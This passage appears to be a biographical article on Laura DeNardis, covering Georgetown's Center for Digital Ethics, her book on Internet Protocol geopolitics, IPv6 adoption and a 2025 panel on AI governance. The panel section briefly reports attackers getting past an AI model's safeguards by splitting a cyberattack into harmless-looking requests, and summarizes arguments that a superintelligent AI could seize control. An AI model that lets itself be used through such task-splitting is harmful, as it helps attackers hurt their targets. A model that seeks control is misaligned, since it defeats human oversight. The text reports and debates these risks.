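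Falencik doubted that people have to accept connected devices, since many are trivial and consumers can refuse them. That is true of a talking doll, but refusing devices does not help someone who depends on a connected power grid or whose website is under attack from other people's cameras. O'Connor (2020), writing for the London School of Economics in *Book Review*, recommended the book to both specialists and the public.

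John Thornhill put *The Internet in Everything* on the *Financial Times* list of the best technology books of 2020 and called it "sobering and important" (quoted by the bookseller Schweitzer Online). In late 2020, *Wired UK* named DeNardis one of "32 innovators who are building a better future". The list's web address contains the year 2021, but Reuben College's *Change everything* (2020) describes it as a look ahead that the magazine published as 2020 drew to a close. Crocker's message to the Internet-history mailing list, *recognizing Ginny Strazisar* (2020), confirms the year by quoting a link to the *Wired UK* list that Vint Cerf had shared by December 3, 2020.

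## Georgetown, digital ethics and AI, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 DeNardis moved from American University to Georgetown. On July 25 Georgetown's new Center for Digital Ethics announced that she would be the first holder of the university's endowed chair in Technology, Ethics, and Society. She also became a professor in the graduate program in communication, culture and technology, and a research professor at the center, which she would help start. A week later the center reported that she had been elected a life member of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, "for her expertise in global cyber policy".

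The provost's office made her the first director of the Center for Digital Ethics in October 2023, according to the center's *All News and Announcements*. She still held the chair and the directorship in 2026, according to her biography in the University of Maryland Bahá'í Chair's *Annual Lecture 2026* (2026).

DeNardis listed four research projects in Georgetown University's interview on her arrival, *CCT Welcomes the Arrival of New Faculty Member, Laura DeNardis*. The first was on the design of quantum communication and its standards. The second was on disinformation that targets the Internet's infrastructure as well as its content. The third was on the Interplanetary Internet, an international effort to extend the network into the solar system. She called this project "anticipatory governance", meaning that she wanted to work out the policy problems in advance. The fourth was a history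 of political struggles over the Internet Protocol, which she was finishing with co-authors.

### The center and its students

DeNardis describes digital ethics more by its aims than by a definition. In Georgetown University's *Laura DeNardis Named Director of the Center for Digital Ethics*, she said the goal was to "build a more ethical digital future" and to influence how people design and govern technology. She thought this was urgent because digital technologies had moved from screens into the physical world, as she had argued in *The Internet in Everything*. She also said that AI, connected devices and quantum computing were advancing faster than the laws and ethical guidelines for them.

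This makes ethics partly a job for engineers, because whoever decides what a sensor records is also making a decision about privacy. Her mission statement in the Center for Digital Ethics' *About Us* accordingly includes designing systems as well as criticizing them. But its stated purpose, "the betterment of humanity", is too general to settle much when privacy conflicts with safety.

The center has research programs in cybersecurity ethics, AI ethics, technology governance and digital wellbeing. In September 2026 it held a forum on how to protect children on social media without giving up freedom of expression or privacy. The same month it announced a study of AI-generated summaries and human memory that the computer scientist Yoshi Kohno co-authored. The center also hosts critics of the industry, including Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who spoke there in April 2026 about *The AI Con*, their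 book on how to fight what they see as hype from big technology companies.

Georgetown started three undergraduate programs in technology, ethics and society during DeNardis's first year there: a major, a minor, and a concentration within the ordinary computer science degree. The major, called computer science, ethics, and society, combines technical training with the study of ethics, law and policy. Students can go on to build software or work in technology law and policy. The major combines fields that DeNardis studied separately, first as an engineer and then, more than a decade later, as a doctoral student.

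In 2023 DeNardis said "we have launched" these programs, and her colleagues must have done much of the planning, because the programs opened in the fall of 2022, only weeks after Georgetown announced her chair. The Hoya (2022), Georgetown's student newspaper, traced them to the university's Tech & Society Initiative, which dates from 2019. By 2026 Georgetown University counted 80 students in them.

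### Back to the Internet Protocol

In 2025 DeNardis published *Geopolitics at the Internet's Core*, the history she had been finishing in 2022. She wrote it with Nanette Levinson and Francesca Musiani, who had edited books with her before, and Fiona Alexander, a former official at the Commerce Department agency that oversaw ICANN. The four argue that technical infrastructure has become a proxy for political and economic power. Besides the protocol's text, the book covers the addresses, the equipment, related systems such as the DNS, and the institutions that run them all.

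In *Geopolitics at the Internet's Core* (2026), a post for the Public Interest Technology Group, Alexander explained why governments care so much about this part of the Internet. The network can't run without it. Its resources are finite, which raises questions of fairness. Addresses can help identify people, and whoever controls the right point can cut others off. Private or multistakeholder bodies have handed out these resources, mostly without a market, and governments question their right to do so. Alexander added that governments are drawn to such control points whether or not using them works.

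The new book organizes the history around three struggles. The first two, over whether to use the Internet's own protocols or ISO's and over the move from IPv4 to IPv6, were the core of DeNardis's dissertation. The third concerned American oversight of names and numbers. When she wrote about it in 2006, governments had just failed to agree on a change; the book follows the dispute to its end in 2016. It also covers later conflicts, such as Ukraine's request after the Russian invasion to cut Russia off from the Internet. The book draws eight "levers of power" from these cases and suggests that the same scheme could help people analyze other technologies.

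In *Geopolitics at the Internet's Core*, a review written in French, the network engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer (2025) welcomed a book about the Internet itself rather than the handful of American social networks that run on it. He found the book technically correct, which he said was not true of everything written on the politics of the Internet. He was also glad that it covered subjects other authors neglect, such as the attacks on AFRINIC, Africa's address registry.

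Bortzmeyer's main complaint was a strong American bias. He wrote that the book referred to constitutional protections of free expression, although the First Amendment restrains only the state and leaves companies free to suppress speech. The criticism is especially awkward for DeNardis, because she had been arguing since 2012 that private companies exercise much of the control. He also thought the book was too kind to ICANN and the Internet Society.

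He had a related worry about Alexander, who had been a leading participant in the handover of ICANN. He valued her inside knowledge but found her preface one-sided and self-flattering. The problem goes beyond the preface, because Alexander compared her role over the four years of writing to that of a "permanent interviewee". The dissertation had relied on messages that engineers wrote during the dispute, which readers can still look up. Officials can recall things that no archive has, but their memories are harder to check, and in this case the official was also an author.

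Tarah Wheeler, a cybersecurity executive, was more enthusiastic. In *A Cenotaph for Internet Freedom*, she read the book as a memorial to a time when engineers ran the Internet by consensus. She thought its most powerful argument was that states are dividing the network along national borders. She praised it for explaining the technology to policymakers and the politics to engineers. Her one real complaint was that the four authors repeated themselves, explaining 32-bit addresses several times.

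The two reviewers disagreed about China. Wheeler was fascinated by the evidence that China had tried to move standards-setting from the IETF to the International Telecommunication Union, where she thought it would stall. Bortzmeyer thought the book gave far too much space to New IP, a Chinese proposal for a new protocol. He said it was never more than a few slides and had alarmed Americans more than it occupied the Chinese. Both could be right, since a protocol that exists only on slides doesn't threaten the Internet Protocol, but proposing it to a UN agency can still be an attempt to change who sets the standards.

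### Half the Internet, by one count

IPv6 has spread slowly. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026), written for the Internet Society, reports that the share of Google's users connecting over IPv6 first passed half on March 28, 2026, when Google measured it at 50.10 percent. The society's average across several sources was 43 percent.

The Asia-Pacific address registry, APNIC, measured 42 percent in April. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) attributes the gap between its figure and Google's mainly to weighting. APNIC measures each economy separately and weights it by its number of Internet users, so an economy where Google collects few samples still gets its full weight. Together, the two figures suggest that between two-fifths and half of users could connect over IPv6 in the spring of 2026, more than thirty years after the IETF chose it.

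Many countries are far from the average. Ford gives 73 percent for France and 72 for India, but 10 for Spain, 4 for Egypt, and low figures for most of Africa. Africa had also received few of the older addresses, and the plentiful supply of IPv6 addresses has not yet done much to make up for that.

APNIC's explanation is economic. Older operators had already paid for IPv4 networks and kept using them, often by letting many customers share one address. A newcomer such as Reliance Jio, an Indian mobile operator, had no such investment and could save money by building on IPv6. This fits DeNardis's early finding that governments' deadlines did little to bring about a switch.

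### AI and the infrastructure beneath it

DeNardis discussed AI on a panel in Washington on November 21, 2025, with Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Miriam Vogel, who runs the nonprofit EqualAI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, *The Rules of AI*, she began by breaking the subject into parts, much as she had once done with "Internet governance". She said AI is a very general name for technologies that perform tasks human intelligence can perform. Chatbots are one kind, and other systems read images or handle speech. Even a chatbot depends on several layers: chips, data, cloud computing, the language model, and security for all of them.

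Nguyen named the groups he thought were governing AI in practice, including the leading laboratories, cloud companies and employers. DeNardis added the companies whose infrastructure they rely on. AI runs over the Internet, so it depends on satellites, network operators and the exchange points where networks meet. Someone can moderate or disrupt what passes through each of these. She expected governments to use AI's infrastructure for unrelated political ends, as they had used the domain name system for censorship and copyright enforcement.

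The comparison is useful but not exact, because AI has no central directory like the DNS, where changing one record affects everyone. A government can order a company to withdraw its chatbot, but people who have downloaded a model can keep running it on their own machines. The physical layers are probably a closer parallel, since a few companies make the advanced chips and data centers are hard to hide.

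She also saw the old argument over cyber sovereignty returning as "AI sovereignty", the idea that each state should control its own AI. She expected it to show up in competition for rare earth metals, in the location of data centers and in laws that keep data within a country. She said international discussions were turning from multistakeholder governance to agreements among governments. She objected that talk of sovereignty, including books by academics, was "not matching how things actually work". She did not elaborate during the panel, but her list of layers gives one reason. A country can pass its own AI law and still depend on foreign chips, cloud services and models.

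She discussed a cyberattack that Anthropic had recently disclosed and attributed to Chinese state actors. The attackers got around the safeguards on Anthropic's AI by splitting their work into small requests that each looked harmless. She recalled the company estimating that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work without human help. Nguyen objected to calling this a hack of the AI, because the attackers had misused a working system rather than broken into it. The distinction matters for defense because fixing software flaws does not prevent the misuse of software that works as intended. DeNardis pointed out that defenders rely on AI too, for instance to detect floods of traffic meant to knock a site offline.

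### Testing for bias, and talking to machines

Hoyt Webb, a company lawyer, asked how employers could protect themselves when they buy AI tools without knowing how the makers trained them. His example was a lawsuit over alleged racial bias in résumé-screening software from Workday, which he said more than a hundred companies had used. Answering "as an engineer", DeNardis said that bias can enter through the data, the algorithm, the model, the application built on the model, or the way people use it, so someone has to test each of these points. She said nobody can check every output, but a company could check 1 or 5 percent of them, preferably with a person involved.

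Sampling is sensible, but the number of cases matters more than the percentage. One percent of a million screened résumés is 10,000, enough to reveal fairly small differences between groups, while one percent of 2,000 is 20, which would reveal almost nothing. A small employer would therefore have to check a much larger share or rely on tests by the software's maker.

DeNardis also said that the biases come from people and would remain if you took the AI away. They do come from people, but Webb's example shows that software can make their effects worse. Prejudiced recruiters at a hundred employers will make different mistakes, so an applicant rejected by one may be hired by another. If all the employers use the same faulty tool, it may reject the same applicant every time.

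Another questioner asked whether it was harmful to talk about AI as if it were human. DeNardis replied that she had asked her students to make deepfakes, or convincing fake recordings or images. One team cloned her voice and used it to invite everyone to a reality show called *Dancing with DeNardis*. It was funny, but it sounded so much like her that she decided never again to use voice recognition to get into a bank account.

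She had also made a chatbot that she could "become friends with", and caught herself using that phrase. She called talking to it "a meaningless, vacuous experience", but admitted that she had sometimes felt, for an instant, that it was talking to her. She worried about young people who think such a relationship is real. She blamed science fiction, in part, and a lack of words for what these machines do. She advised people to remember that a chatbot is a machine and to find a new vocabulary for it.

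### The argument about takeover

Nelson Cunningham, a former State Department official in the audience, brought up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. As he summarized it, a superintelligent AI would have no use for people and would take the power and land they live on. He asked how to keep AI from seizing control.

DeNardis called such arguments "really problematic". Anyone who truly believed them, she said, could only try to stop AI, which would sacrifice benefits such as the drug discovery her medical colleagues were doing with the same technologies. She also said the fear distracted people from problems they already had: the future of work, who is liable when AI causes harm, how to design for risk and safety, and intellectual property. She later returned to intellectual property, asking who owns a screenplay or a song that someone wrote with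 AI's help. She thought regulators needed to clarify a lot about this, and noted that some people who used to want the strongest possible copyright now wanted the weakest.

Vogel disagreed about how to treat the fear. She said that it "shouldn't be minimized, but it also shouldn't take precedence". Her book on governing AI lists nine kinds of risk, including loss of control, job losses, privacy and environmental damage, and she wanted organizations to have a system that deals with all of them. Nguyen had already argued that people who can't secure today's systems have little hope of containing a more powerful one. If he is right, work on present problems also prepares people for loss of control, and the two compete less than DeNardis suggested. DeNardis offered no evidence that worry about takeover was drawing effort away from the problems she listed. But time and political attention are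 limited, and Vogel's "yes, and" approach leaves open what to do first.

DeNardis's premise that a believer could only try to stop AI has not held up well. One of her own examples, a letter with some 30,000 signatures, was a call to "slow down AI", in her words, which is less than stopping it. *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Altman described the danger as AI moving too fast for people to follow. *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) discusses a September 12 essay in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for slower progress. In *Holding up more voices in this big week*, Palfrey (2026) wrote that the leaders of three of the biggest AI companies seemed to agree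 that day to moderate the pace, but took their words with "a very big grain of salt". Still, someone who thinks disaster is likely only if AI outruns the safeguards has a good reason to slow it down without ending it. DeNardis's premise fits Yudkowsky and Soares much better, since they want a halt.

DeNardis returned to AI in 2026 with a lecture at the University of Maryland, "AI Governance for the Common Good", which her center reported on October 7. The abstract uses the phrase "Artificial Society" for a world of chatbots, companion robots and AI agents, and does not mention takeover. Several of its questions, such as who owns culture and who is responsible when an autonomous system causes harm, come from the panel. Others concern how to prove that someone is a live person, and what cyber governance means once humans no longer carry out hacks. She proposed to approach these questions through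 the history of Internet governance.
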